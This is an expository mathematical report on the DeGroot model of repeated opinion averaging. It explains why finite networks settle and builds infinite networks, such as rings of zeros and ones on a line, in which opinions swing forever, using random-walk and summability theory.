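# Convergence of naive learning in infinite networks: when repeated averaging settles and when it does not

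## How averaging works, and why finite groups settle

Naive learning, a topic in probability theory and the economics of networks, concerns people who form opinions by averaging. Each person starts with an estimate of some unknown quantity, hears the current estimates of a few acquaintances, and replaces their own estimate with an average. They repeat this in the next round, using their acquaintances' updated estimates. Economists call this naive because the people in the model never consider where an acquaintance's opinion came from, or how much of it reflects their own earlier opinion.

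Repeated averaging eventually settles in a finite group where everybody can hear from everybody else, directly or through others. The one exception is that opinions may oscillate, which a small change to the weights prevents. In an infinite population, opinions can keep changing forever, either because of how the starting opinions are arranged or because some agents have far more neighbours than others.

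### The DeGroot rule

The averaging rule is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), he described how people who each hold their own subjective probability distribution for the same unknown quantity could arrive at a common one. The procedure works equally well if each person gives a single number as an estimate.

Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a forerunner of the idea in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017). In 1956 the social psychologist John French proposed a special case in which people take the plain mean of all the opinions they can see, including their own. French wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to move the group's final opinion. He stated conditions for consensus without proving them, and Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. DeGroot came to the same model from applied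 statistics, where an earlier proposal defined a panel of experts' consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game and needed an optimisation program to find it. Repeated averaging was far simpler, and no expert had to know what the whole panel thought. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), Mossel and Tamuz credit DeGroot with applying standard results about Markov chains (random processes whose next step depends only on the present position) to a social setting.

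Write f_t(i) for the opinion of agent i after t rounds, and P(i,j) for the weight that agent i puts on agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. The DeGroot rule is then

f_(t+1)(i) = Σ_j P(i,j) f_t(j),

or, with the opinions stacked in a column and the weights arranged in a table P, simply f_(t+1) = P f_t. The weights stay the same in every round, so t rounds of talk amount to multiplying the starting opinions by P t times over: f_t = P^t f_0.

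The example used throughout has three agents, A, B and C, in a row. A and C each hear B, and B hears both of them. Each agent takes an equal average of their own opinion and their neighbours' opinions. The rows of P are therefore (1/2, 1/2, 0) for A, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for B and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for C. A and B start at 0, and C starts at 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo use the same trio to illustrate French's model.

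| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.287 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| Limit | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

In this table, the gap between C and A halves in every round, because C's new opinion minus A's is (B + C)/2 − (A + B)/2 = (C − A)/2. The sum 2A + 3B + 2C never changes, because substituting the three updating formulas into it gives the same expression. The sum equals 2 at the start, so if all three opinions end at a common number x, then 7x = 2 and x = 2/7. The final opinion is thus a weighted average of the starting ones, with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

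### Settling, agreement and learning

Mossel and Tamuz distinguish between settling, agreement and learning. An agent's opinion *settles* if it approaches one fixed number over time. The group reaches *agreement* if all its members' opinions approach the same number, and it *learns* if that number is the true value of the quantity they are estimating.

A group can settle without agreeing. Two villages that never speak to each other will each settle, but in general on different numbers. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the plainest case of agreement without learning: if everybody listens only to one particular agent, they all converge to that agent's initial information, including any error in it. The trio above settles and agrees. Whether it learns depends on what the truth was, but 2/7 is a slightly odd summary of what the three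 knew between them, since the plain average of 0, 0 and 1 is 1/3. B's starting opinion counted for more than C's only because B stands in the middle.

### Opinions as positions of a random walk

To follow an opinion over many rounds, one needs to know how much of each starting opinion has found its way into it. Take A after two rounds. A's opinion is then half of A's round-one opinion plus half of B's. The former was itself half A and half B, and the latter was a third of each agent. Multiplying out gives

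f_2(A) = 5/12 f_0(A) + 5/12 f_0(B) + 1/6 f_0(C).

Each coefficient is a sum over routes through the network, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. The only two-step route from A to C goes through B and contributes 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Two routes lead from A back to A. Staying put twice contributes 1/4, and going to B and returning contributes 1/6, for a total of 5/12.

These are also the probabilities for an imaginary walker who starts at A and, whenever at agent i, steps to agent j with probability P(i,j). Let w_t(i,j) be the chance that a walker starting from i is at j after t steps. Then for every agent and every round

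f_t(i) = Σ_j w_t(i,j) f_0(j).

The proof is by induction on t. At time 0 the walker has not moved, so the formula is trivial. If it holds for every agent after t rounds, then agent i's next opinion is the average of Σ_j w_t(k,j) f_0(j) over the agents k that i listens to. The coefficient of f_0(j) in this average is Σ_k P(i,k) w_t(k,j). This is the chance of stepping from i to some k and then reaching j in t more steps, which is w_(t+1)(i,j).

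So w_t(i,j) is the *influence weight* of j on i at time t, the share of j's starting opinion in i's current opinion. Mossel and Tamuz describe an agent's opinion as the expected value of the starting opinion at the walker's current position. The walker moves from listener to source, against the flow of information. It is only a bookkeeping device, because the agents themselves do nothing random.

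Questions about opinions can be restated as questions about where a random walk is likely to be, so a century of mathematics applies to them. If the influence weights approach fixed values, the opinions of a finite group must settle, whatever they were at the start.

### The finite convergence theorem

The theorem uses two conditions. A network is *strongly connected* if a chain of attention leads from every agent to every other. A loop is a route that starts and ends at the same agent, and a network is *aperiodic* if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An agent who puts some weight on their own opinion forms a loop of length 1, so one such agent is enough to make a strongly connected network aperiodic.

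Golub and Jackson state that in a finite, strongly connected network, opinions settle from every starting point if and only if the network is aperiodic, and that when they settle, they all reach the same number, Σ_j π(j) f_0(j), where the weights π are the same for everyone. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) give the same criterion in *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey covering several disciplines.

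The steps in the argument that finite groups settle need checking because they may fail when the population is infinite. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it or fall below the smallest, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. The gap between them therefore cannot grow, but this alone does not force it to close. The proof that it closes uses a number of rounds, r, after which every agent's opinion contains a positive share of everyone's starting opinion. Connection and aperiodicity together guarantee that such an r exists. Because the group is finite, the table of influence weights at time r has finitely many entries, all positive, and therefore has a smallest positive entry, c.

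Let M be the highest opinion at some moment and m the lowest. Over the next r rounds, each agent mixes in at least a share c of both the highest and the lowest opinion, and so ends between m + c(M − m) and M − c(M − m). The gap between the highest and lowest opinions is then at most (1 − 2c) times its old size. It shrinks by at least that factor in every further block of r rounds, so it goes to zero, and everyone else's opinion stays between the two. In the trio, r is 2 and c is 1/6, which guarantees that the gap shrinks by at least a third every two rounds. It actually shrinks by three quarters, so the argument underestimates the speed, but it shows both that opinions settle and that the agents agree.

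The final weights π satisfy π(j) = Σ_i π(i) P(i,j), so an agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the attention that listener gives it. When links run both ways and everybody splits attention equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of opinions it averages. A averages two opinions, B three and C two, so their influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

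An agent's final weight also equals 1 divided by the average time the walker takes to return to that agent. From B, the walker stays put with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves to an end of the row, from which it takes two steps on average to get back. The average return time is 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 7/3, so B's weight is 3/7.

In a group that is not strongly connected, some sets of agents listen to nobody outside the set. Opinions in such a closed set evolve independently of everyone else's. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the general criterion for finite networks in terms of minimal closed sets, which are those that contain no smaller closed set. Opinions settle from every starting point exactly when each minimal closed set is aperiodic, and they reach agreement from every starting point exactly when there is only one such set and it is aperiodic.

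### Alternation, and how a little self-weight removes it

Without aperiodicity, opinions in a finite group can cycle forever. The standard example has two agents who each adopt the other's opinion. If one starts at 0 and the other at 1, they swap opinions every round. The trio behaves similarly if its members stop counting their own opinions, so that A and C copy B while B takes the mean of A and C. Starting again from 0, 0, 1, the opinions become 0, 1/2, 0, then 1/2, 0, 1/2, and alternate between these two states forever.

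Each of these networks splits into two camps, with every link running between the camps. A walker who starts in one camp is in the other after every odd number of steps, so the influence weights alternate between the camps and never converge. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* that this is the only obstacle to convergence in finite networks with two-way links and equal weights. In such networks, each agent's opinions in even rounds converge, as do those in odd rounds, and the two limits are equal if the network does not split into two camps. One-way links allow longer cycles. For example, if three agents in a ring each copy the next, their opinions repeat every three rounds.

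The problem goes away if each agent keeps a share s of its own opinion, with s strictly between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining 1 − s to the old weighted average. The new table is sI + (1 − s)P, where I is the table that leaves every opinion unchanged. The final weights stay the same, because any π that satisfies the balance equation for P also satisfies it for the new table. In the version of the trio without self-weight, those weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With s = 1/2, the opinions are 0, 1/4 and 1/2, then 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and they converge to 1/4.

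A strongly connected network settles if even one agent puts some weight on its own opinion, as Golub and Jackson point out, and sometimes no agent needs to. In their three-agent example, the first agent splits its attention between the second and third, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. No agent counts its own opinion, but the group still settles because the loops have lengths 2 and 3. The final weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If the third agent copied the first instead, every loop would have even length and the alternation would return.

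All of this depends on everyone updating at the same time. In *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022) let each agent update at independent random times and find that a finite strongly connected network then always reaches agreement, even if it is periodic. In the two-agent example, whoever updates first copies the other and they agree from then on, so chance decides whether they settle on 0 or 1. Alternation is therefore a rather superficial failure, and the rest of this report can safely rule it out by assuming that agents give some weight to their own opinions.

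### How many signals an opinion is worth

Settling and agreement are defined without reference to the truth, but defining learning requires an assumption about where the starting opinions come from. The usual one is *independent signals*: f_0(j) = μ + ε_j, where μ is the truth and the errors ε_j are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. Let σ² be the variance of a single signal.

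An agent's opinion at time t is then a weighted sum of independent signals. Its mean is μ, because the weights sum to 1. Multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add, so

Var f_t(i) = σ² Σ_j w_t(i,j)².

Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2025), in *The edge-averaging process on graphs with random initial opinions*, prove the corresponding identity for a related process in which random pairs of neighbours meet and average their opinions. The weights in that process depend on which pairs meet, so the identity uses the expected sum of squared weights instead of the sum itself.

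A plain average of n signals has variance σ²/n. We can therefore measure an opinion's accuracy by its *effective number of signals*, 1 / Σ_j w_t(i,j)², which is the number of independent signals whose plain average would be equally accurate. In the trio's final opinion, the squared weights sum to (4 + 9 + 4)/49 = 17/49, so the effective number is 49/17, or about 2.9 out of a possible 3.

A starts with 1 effective signal, has 2 after one round and about 2.67 after two, and approaches 2.88 from below. B has all 3 after one round, because it averages the three starting opinions equally. B ought to stop there, but the rule has it average again, and its effective number drops to 2.84 before levelling out at 2.88. The loss comes from double counting, since B's own signal makes up half of what A and C each report in round one.

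If signals follow a normal distribution and agents weight each other by the precision of their signals, the first round of averaging is correct Bayesian updating, as Golub and Jackson explain. Repeating the same averaging is naive, because agents treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of everything those neighbours have heard, whereas a Bayesian agent would discount repeated information. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017) call this assumption imperfect recall in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*.

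The damage is slight in the trio and need not be serious in a large group. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight, since Σ w² ≤ max w × Σ w = max w, and at least the square of the largest weight. The effective number of signals therefore grows without limit exactly when the largest influence weight shrinks to zero, which is also Golub and Jackson's condition for a growing society to end up near the truth.

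### What changes when the population is infinite

An infinite population in this literature means countably many agents, who can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mossel and Tamuz also assume that each agent listens to only finitely many others, although infinitely many may listen to the same agent. The DeGroot rule then works as before, because every average has finitely many terms. The random-walk formula still holds, and after t rounds an agent's opinion depends only on the finitely many agents within t steps.

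Infinite populations are an idealisation of large ones. Part of the justification is that if a finite network and an infinite one are identical out to distance t around some agent, including the weights and starting opinions, that agent's opinion after t rounds is the same in both. The infinite network therefore describes the period before the opinions of distant agents can have any influence, and in a very large society that period may be all that matters. Elboim and colleagues argue similarly in their work on edge-averaging that when a network is massive, it is more natural to follow the opinion of one fixed agent than to wait for the whole population to agree, and that the resulting bounds need not depend on the network's size.

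Infinitely many independent signals together reveal the truth exactly, so any error that remains in an infinite network comes from the communication rather than a shortage of evidence. *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* (2013), a study of agents who copy the majority of their neighbours, treats zero error on an infinite network as the counterpart of near-zero error on a large finite one. However, Golub and Jackson first let time run to find where each finite group ends up and then let the groups grow, whereas in an infinite network the population is already infinite before time runs.

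That reversal breaks the convergence proof, which requires a smallest influence weight c and a number of rounds after which everybody has heard from everybody. In an infinite population where each agent listens to finitely many others, no number of rounds is enough. The highest opinion still cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, but the gap between them may never close. If everyone within a thousand steps of an agent starts at 0, that agent will stay at 0 for a thousand rounds, whatever opinions lie beyond. An infinite population can contain such an agent for every distance, however large, as well as agents surrounded by ones to the same distance.

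Each agent could still settle even if a gap across the whole population never closed. A more damaging problem is that the final weights may not exist. The influence weights can only approach a set of weights π that satisfies the balance equation above. A finite connected network always has such a π. According to the lecture notes *Long-run behaviour*, an infinite one has it if and only if the walk is positive recurrent, which means that the walker's average time to return is finite. Another set of notes, *Markov chains*, accordingly lists the existence of π among the assumptions of the convergence theorem for countably many positions.

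The assumption can hold in an infinite population. If every agent puts half their weight on agent 1, the walker returns to agent 1 in two steps on average, so final weights exist and everyone settles. But in the most ordinary kind of network, where links are two-way and agents split their attention equally, the final weights would have to be proportional to the number of opinions each agent averages. Those numbers add up to infinity over infinitely many agents, so they can't be rescaled into weights that sum to 1.

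On a connected network of that kind, each influence weight w_t(i,j) tends to zero as t grows, although the weights sum to 1 in every round. The walker becomes less and less likely to be at any particular agent, so the starting opinions of any finite set of agents eventually lose their influence. If a thousand agents start at 1 and everyone else starts at 0, every opinion tends to 0. This argument doesn't work when infinitely many agents start at each value, and the finite theorem does fail there. Amir and colleagues point out that some starting opinions on an infinite network can keep an agent oscillating forever. Where an agent's opinion goes then depends on how the starting opinions are arranged across the growing region over which the agent averages.

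## A line of agents whose opinions never settle

One of the simplest infinite networks is a line with an agent at every integer, each listening to the agents on its left and right. No agent is more central than any other. Yet Elboim and colleagues found starting opinions, all of them 0 or 1, from which the agents' opinions never settle. Amir and colleagues also note that the DeGroot rule diverges from some starting opinions on the infinite line. The divergence is due entirely to the arrangement of the starting opinions, and independent signals would produce such an arrangement with probability zero.

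### Rings of zeros and ones

The starting opinions are symmetric around agent 0. A *ring* is the set of agents, on both sides, between two given distances from agent 0. Everyone within distance 256 starts at 0. From there to about 4.3 billion, everyone starts at 1. The next ring starts at 0 again and extends to about 3.4 × 10^38. In general, the k-th ring ends at distance 4^(4^k), so each edge is the fourth power of the one before. Agents in the k-th ring start at 0 if k is odd and at 1 if k is even.

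Suppose that in each round every agent averages its own opinion and its two neighbours' opinions with equal weights. Elboim and colleagues leave out the agent's own opinion, which changes only the constants below. The imaginary walker whose position gives the influence weights then moves one place left, stays put or moves one place right, each with probability 1/3. Each step has mean 0 and variance 2/3, so after t steps the walker's typical distance from the start, defined as the standard deviation of its position, is √(2t/3), or about 0.82√t.

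The walker's distance grows only as the square root of time, so at certain moments it has almost certainly left the inner rings but cannot yet have crossed the current one. To find these moments, let r be the inner edge of a ring whose outer edge is r^4, and consider agent 0's opinion in round r^4.

The walker moves at most one place per step, so after r^4 steps it is still within distance r^4. No starting opinion from outside the ring has any influence yet.

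The walker's typical distance is about r^2, far beyond r, but it could still have returned to the inner region, so the proof needs a bound on that chance. After t steps, the probability of being at any particular place is at most C/√t for some constant C, which is C/r^2 when t = r^4. The inner region contains 2r + 1 places, so the chance of being in it is at most (2r + 1)C/r^2, which is roughly 2C/r.

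All the remaining influence weight belongs to agents in the ring, who all started with the same opinion. So in round r^4, agent 0's opinion is within a constant times 1/r of that opinion. In the notation of Elboim and colleagues, the round is t_k = 4^(4^k) and the error is at most a constant times 4^(−4^(k−1)).

For the second ring, r = 256. In round 4.3 billion, the walker is typically about 53,500 places from the middle. The 513 agents in the inner block together hold about 0.4% of the influence, so agent 0's opinion is about 0.996. By round 3.4 × 10^38, the third ring holds nearly all the influence and the opinion has fallen to about two ten-billionths. It then climbs back towards 1. The opinion continues to alternate in this way, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often, so it has no limit.

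### Rings that end at powers of ten

Those distances are convenient for a proof but hard to picture. Opinions also fail to settle with much smaller rings, ending at distances 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The starting opinions again alternate from ring to ring: 0 up to distance 10, 1 from 11 to 100, 0 from 101 to 1,000.

Each ring is now only ten times as wide as the one before, so the distribution of the walker's position always spreads over more than one ring. By the central limit theorem, the walker's position after a large number of steps t is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s = √(2t/3). The influence of a ring between distances a and b is therefore approximately the probability that a standard normal variable has absolute value between a/s and b/s.

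In round 31 million, for example, s is about 4,546. A standard normal variable is below 1,000/4,546 = 0.22 in absolute value with probability 0.174, and below 10,000/4,546 = 2.2 with probability 0.972. The ring from 1,001 to 10,000, which started at 1, therefore has 0.972 − 0.174 = 0.798 of the influence. The only other nearby agents who started at 1 are those from 11 to 100, and they add about 0.016, so agent 0's opinion is about 0.81.

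| Round | Typical distance of walker | Most influential ring | Its starting opinion | Opinion of agent 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | 4.5 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3,100 | 45 | 11 to 100 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 310,000 | 455 | 101 to 1,000 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 31 million | 4,546 | 1,001 to 10,000 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3.1 billion | 45,461 | 10,001 to 100,000 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 310 billion | 454,606 | 100,001 to 1 million | 1 | 0.81 |

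From the second row on, these rounds lie at or near the turning points. The early values differ slightly because there are few rings inside the current one. Later swings repeat almost exactly, between about 0.186 and 0.814, because multiplying all distances by 10 gives the same rings with 0 and 1 exchanged. The only exception is the region around the middle, whose influence fades. The walker needs 100 times as many rounds to get 10 times as far, so each swing takes about 100 times as long as the last.

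The size of the swings depends on how fast the rings grow. If each ring ended at only twice the distance of the one before, agent 0's opinion would, by the same calculation, swing between about 0.47 and 0.53. With a factor of 100, it would swing between about 0.03 and 0.97. In the original example the factor grows without limit, so agent 0's opinion comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

Rings of constant width would not keep opinions from settling. If the line consisted of alternating blocks of ten zeros and ten ones, the walker's position would soon be spread over many blocks of both kinds, and every opinion would settle at 1/2. To prevent this, the blocks have to grow as fast as the region over which an agent averages.

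### Smaller and smaller steps that add up

Anyone watching this line for a while would probably conclude that it was settling. With the equal-thirds rule, an agent's change of opinion in one round is

f_(t+1)(i) − f_t(i) = [f_t(i+1) − 2f_t(i) + f_t(i−1)] / 3.

An agent's opinion changes only to the extent that it differs from the average of its two neighbours' opinions. Repeated averaging shrinks this difference. The normal approximation limits the change in any agent's opinion in round t to about 0.24/t, whatever the starting opinions between 0 and 1. After a million rounds, no opinion changes by more than about a quarter of a millionth per round.

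Steps that shrink to zero need not lead to a limit, however. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound, so steps of size 0.24/t can add up to any distance. Between round 3,100 and round 310,000, they can add up to 0.24 × ln 100, or about 1.1. Agent 0's opinion falls by about 0.61 in that time, from 0.79 to 0.18. In the next stretch, which is a hundred times longer, the steps can again add up to about 1.1, and the opinion climbs back. A stopping rule that declares an opinion settled once it moves by less than a fixed amount per round would eventually be wrong here, however small the amount.

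Neighbours' opinions also grow closer over time. After t rounds, two neighbours' opinions are averages of the same starting opinions, weighted by the probabilities of where two walkers who start one place apart will be. The opinions can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the walkers' positions, which is the largest difference between the two walkers' probabilities of being in any given set of places. According to Gournay (2026), in *Entropy, isoperimetry and the total variation profile of random walks*, this distance is of order 1/√t on the line if the walker stays put often enough. For the equal-thirds rule it is about 0.49/√t, so in round 31 million no two neighbours' opinions differ by as much as one ten-thousandth.

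An agent 500 places from agent 0 differs from it by at most 500 times the gap between neighbours, so this difference also goes to zero. Every agent on the line therefore eventually follows the same endless swings as agent 0, and none settles. The line as a whole never agrees either, because in any round the agents deep inside distant rings are still at exactly 0 or exactly 1.

The averages even draw on more and more starting opinions. In round 31 million, agent 0's largest influence weight is about 1/11,000, and its effective number of signals is about 16,000. The effective number measures only how widely the weight is spread, and here it is spread over agents who nearly all started with the same opinion. Agent 0 would be very well informed if the starting opinions were independent signals.

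### The same failure in the flow of heat

The formula for an agent's change of opinion is a step-by-step version of the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along an infinite rod. Long before anyone used the fact in the theory of social learning, mathematicians knew that the temperature on such a rod may never settle. *Remarks on space-time behavior in the Cauchy problems of the heat equation* (Yagisita, 2012) credits a 1992 paper by Collet and Eckmann with a simple example in which the starting temperature is bounded and the temperature then oscillates forever.

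Yagisita also restates an older criterion, that the temperature settles at a number c exactly when the plain average of the starting temperatures from −R to R approaches c as R grows. The powers-of-ten pattern fails the corresponding test for opinions because its average over the agents within distance R keeps swinging between about 0.91, when R is the outer edge of a ring of ones, and about 0.09, when R is the outer edge of a ring of zeros. Agent 0's opinion swings less widely because the normal distribution has no sharp edge and so blends neighbouring rings.

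For starting temperatures that vary very slowly with distance, Yagisita also proves that at a late time t, the temperature in the middle is close to the average of the two starting temperatures at distance √t on either side. Suppose, for example, that the starting temperature at distance x is sin(log log x) far from the middle. It rises and falls forever, but so slowly that the whole region the heat has reached is at nearly one temperature. The temperature in the middle then passes through the full range from −1 to 1, but it takes until about time x² to reflect the starting temperature at distance x.

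One can choose in advance how much of the oscillation survives. In *Prescribing oscillation behavior of solutions to the heat equation*, Tsai (2021) takes any four numbers in increasing order and constructs a starting temperature that oscillates between the outer two with increasing distance from the middle, while the temperature in the middle oscillates between the inner two over time. The construction mainly uses a sine wave in the logarithm of distance, a smooth version of the powers-of-ten rings. The more slowly the wave oscillates on that scale, the more of its amplitude reaches the middle.

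### Why self-weight and random timing do not help

Opinions that go up and down forever on the line have a different cause from the alternation in finite groups. The line can also alternate if agents ignore their own opinions, because it then splits into even-numbered and odd-numbered agents. Gournay points out that the total variation distance between walkers who start next to each other then stays at 1 forever, because one is always at an even number when the other is at an odd one. If the even agents start at 0 and the odd ones at 1, every agent's opinion switches between 0 and 1 in each round.

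Under the equal-thirds rule, this checkerboard pattern fades quickly. An agent at 0 between two agents at 1 moves to 2/3, while its neighbours move to 1/3. Each agent's distance from 1/2 shrinks by a factor of three each round.

With the rings, opinions keep swinging even when agents give weight to their own opinions. Self-weight slows the walker, so each swing takes more rounds, but the swings are just as large. Looking only at even rounds doesn't remove them either, because opinions barely change from one round to the next, so the even-round opinions drift up and down like all the others.

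Updating at random times is the other way to stop alternation in a finite group, and it fails here too. Each agent has its own clock, which rings at random, on average once per unit of time, and the agent updates whenever it rings. On an infinite line, infinitely many clocks ring in any interval, however short, so there is no first update from which to start the calculation. Elboim and colleagues therefore define an agent's opinion at time t by working backwards. They put one unit of mass on that agent and go through the clock rings from time t back to time 0. Whenever the clock of an agent that holds mass rings, its mass is split equally among its neighbours. The opinion at time t is the average of the starting opinions, weighted by how much mass each agent holds at time 0.

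The weights now depend on chance, but the expected weight at each place equals the probability that a walker who steps at random times is there. The argument about rings then applies to agent 0's expected opinion, except that a walker with random timing could take more than r^4 steps by time r^4 and leave the ring. The probability of leaving is exponentially small in r^4, so the expected opinion still keeps returning close to 0 and close to 1. Because opinions stay between 0 and 1, if agent 0's opinion approached a limit, its expected value would also approach a limit.

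Agent 0's opinion almost surely swings between values near 0 and values near 1 forever, so the failure to settle does not depend on an unlucky sequence of clock rings. At the times when a ring of zeros dominates agent 0's expected opinion, that expectation is at most a constant times 1/r. Opinions are never negative, so the probability that the actual opinion exceeds 0.01 is at most 100 times that bound. These probabilities have a finite sum over all the rings of zeros because r grows so quickly. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the opinion therefore almost surely exceeds 0.01 at only finitely many of those times. The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged shows that the opinion almost surely falls below 0.99 at only finitely many of the times when a ring of ones dominates.

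## Which infinite networks settle from every starting point

The line is a typical infinite network in this respect. If every agent's influence on some agent i fades to zero, then some set of starting opinions, each 0 or 1, keeps i's opinion from ever settling. Influence fades this way on every infinite connected network where links are two-way, agents have finitely many neighbours and everyone weights the opinions they hear equally. The infinite networks that settle from every start are more hierarchical. In them, a finite set of agents keeps almost all the influence, which also limits how accurate anyone can become.

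### Fading influence leaves room for endless swings

Suppose that for some agent i, the influence weight w_t(i,j) tends to zero for every fixed agent j. Then we can construct, in stages, starting opinions that keep i's opinion from settling. The proof uses only the random-walk formula for opinions.

The construction begins with any finite set of agents, all starting at 0. Each one's influence on agent i fades, so their combined influence also fades and is below 1/10 in some round t_1. Because everybody listens to finitely many others, i's opinion in that round depends on only finitely many agents. Those who don't yet have a starting opinion are given 1. These newly assigned agents hold more than 9/10 of the influence on i in round t_1, so i's opinion is then above 0.9.

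Only finitely many agents have been assigned starting opinions so far, so there is a later round t_2 in which their combined influence on i is below 1/10. If every other agent whose starting opinion affects i's opinion in round t_2 is assigned 0, i's opinion in that round will be below 0.1. Alternating between 1 and 0 in this way sends i's opinion above 0.9 and below 0.1 infinitely often. If the bound of 1/10 shrinks toward 0 from stage to stage, the opinion comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

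The rings on the line are an example of this construction, with intervals as the finite sets. Mossel and Tamuz leave proving that such a start exists on an infinite network as an "easy exercise".

If influence on every agent fades, a small change to the construction keeps all their opinions changing. We number the agents 1, 2, 3 and so on. At stage k, we wait until the agents who already have a starting opinion hold less than 1/10 of the influence on each of agents 1 to k. We then give the new value to everyone else whom any of those k agents has heard from by that time. Every agent is among the first k from some stage on, so no opinion settles.

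### An old theorem about summing sequences

This argument comes from a branch of mathematics that assigns limits to sequences that have no ordinary limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has no limit, but the average of its first n terms approaches 1/2. A more general method takes weighted averages and lists the weights of the t-th average in the t-th row of an infinite table. Agent i's influence weights form such a table, with a row for each round and a column for each agent.

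Mathematicians call a method *regular* if it gives every convergent sequence its ordinary limit. By the Silverman–Toeplitz theorem (Dym and Katsnelson, 2007, *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis*), a method is regular exactly when the entries in each column tend to zero, the row sums tend to 1, and the sums of the absolute values in each row stay bounded. Influence weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so the row conditions hold automatically, and the table is regular exactly when each person's influence on i tends to zero.

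No regular method gives a limit to every sequence of 0s and 1s. This is Steinhaus's theorem, which Leonetti (2020) restates in *Tauberian theorems for ordinary convergence*. The staged construction above proves it for influence weights. Leonetti also recalls a theorem of Hahn's that if a table gives a limit to every sequence of 0s and 1s, it gives one to every bounded sequence.

Regularity can hide the failure, because if the starting opinions approach some number c with increasing distance, every opinion settles at c. Feintuch and Francis (2011), in *Infinite Chains of Kinematic Points*, criticise engineers for building such a start into their models. In these models, each vehicle in an infinite chain adjusts its position to its neighbours', and the squares of the initial displacements have a finite sum, so distant vehicles are almost in place. Every vehicle then returns to its proper position,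 although none can sense where that is. Feintuch and Francis call this an anomaly of the finite-sum assumption. They require only that the displacements be bounded, and some vehicles may then never settle.

If coin tosses decide the starting opinions on the line, the probability of failure is zero, but in a topological sense failing starts are common. By a theorem of Keogh and Petersen, which Leonetti generalises, a regular method gives a limit to only a *meagre* (topologically negligible) set of the subsequences of 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and every pattern of 0s and 1s is such a subsequence. Settling is rare in this sense because, whatever opinions one gives to finitely many agents, one can always choose the others' so that i's opinion later makes another full swing.

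The swings need not be rare either. Leonetti proves that under every regular method, some sequence of 0s and 1s has no limit, even if we ignore any set of rounds whose share of all rounds shrinks to zero.

### Why influence fades on two-way networks

Textbooks usually prove that influence fades on two-way networks using general theorems about Markov chains. A short direct proof also exists, which treats influence itself as an opinion.

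Let d(j) be the number of opinions that agent j averages, including its own. A link between i and j carries weight 1/d(i) in one direction and 1/d(j) in the other. Comparing each route from i to j with the same route backwards gives

d(i) w_t(i,j) = d(j) w_t(j,i).

Let u_t(j) = w_t(i,j)/d(j), which by this identity equals w_t(j,i)/d(i). Since w_t(j,i) is j's opinion after t rounds if i starts at 1 and everyone else at 0, the numbers u_t(j) also follow the DeGroot rule.

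Consider the sum S_t = Σ_j d(j) u_t(j)². Averaging can only reduce it, and the amount by which it falls in one round is

S_t − S_(t+1) = Σ_j Σ_k [u_t(k) − u_(t+1)(j)]²,

where k runs over the agents that j listens to, including j itself. Since S_t starts finite and never becomes negative, these reductions must tend to zero. Every squared difference on the right then tends to zero too, so u_t takes nearly equal values at neighbouring agents in late rounds, and hence across any finite connected set.

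Suppose that u_t(j) exceeded some positive number c in infinitely many rounds. Take a finite connected set around j large enough for its values of d(k) to add up to more than 2/c. In some late round, every agent in the set would have u_t(k) above c/2. Their combined influence on i, which is the sum of d(k) u_t(k), would then exceed 1. That is impossible, so u_t(j) tends to zero, and so does w_t(i,j).

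The proof uses the infinite population only to find a large enough set. It doesn't require the degrees to be bounded, so networks with and without hubs have starting opinions from which nobody settles.

### Networks with final weights

Some influence can also stay with particular agents while the rest moves ever further away. In 1921, Issai Schur found a necessary and sufficient condition for a table to give every bounded sequence a limit, which Dym and Katsnelson also present. For influence weights, it implies that agent i's opinion settles from every bounded start if and only if each w_t(i,j) approaches a fixed number π(j) and these limits sum to 1. The opinion then settles at Σ_j π(j) f_0(j).

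If the final weights sum to 1, i's opinion settles. Some finite set of agents then has at least 99% of the final weight. In late rounds these agents also have about 99% of the current influence, divided among them almost as in the final weights, so agents outside the set can move i's opinion by only about 1% of the range of starting opinions. If the final weights sum to less than 1, the remaining influence keeps passing to new agents, and some pattern of 0s and 1s in those agents' starting opinions keeps i's opinion moving.

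In a strongly connected, aperiodic network, such weights exist exactly when the walk is positive recurrent, meaning its average return time is finite. All agents then share the same weights, so everyone agrees. Otherwise all influence fades, and the walk is either *null recurrent*, meaning the walker is certain to return but the average return time is infinite, or *transient*, meaning the walker may never return.

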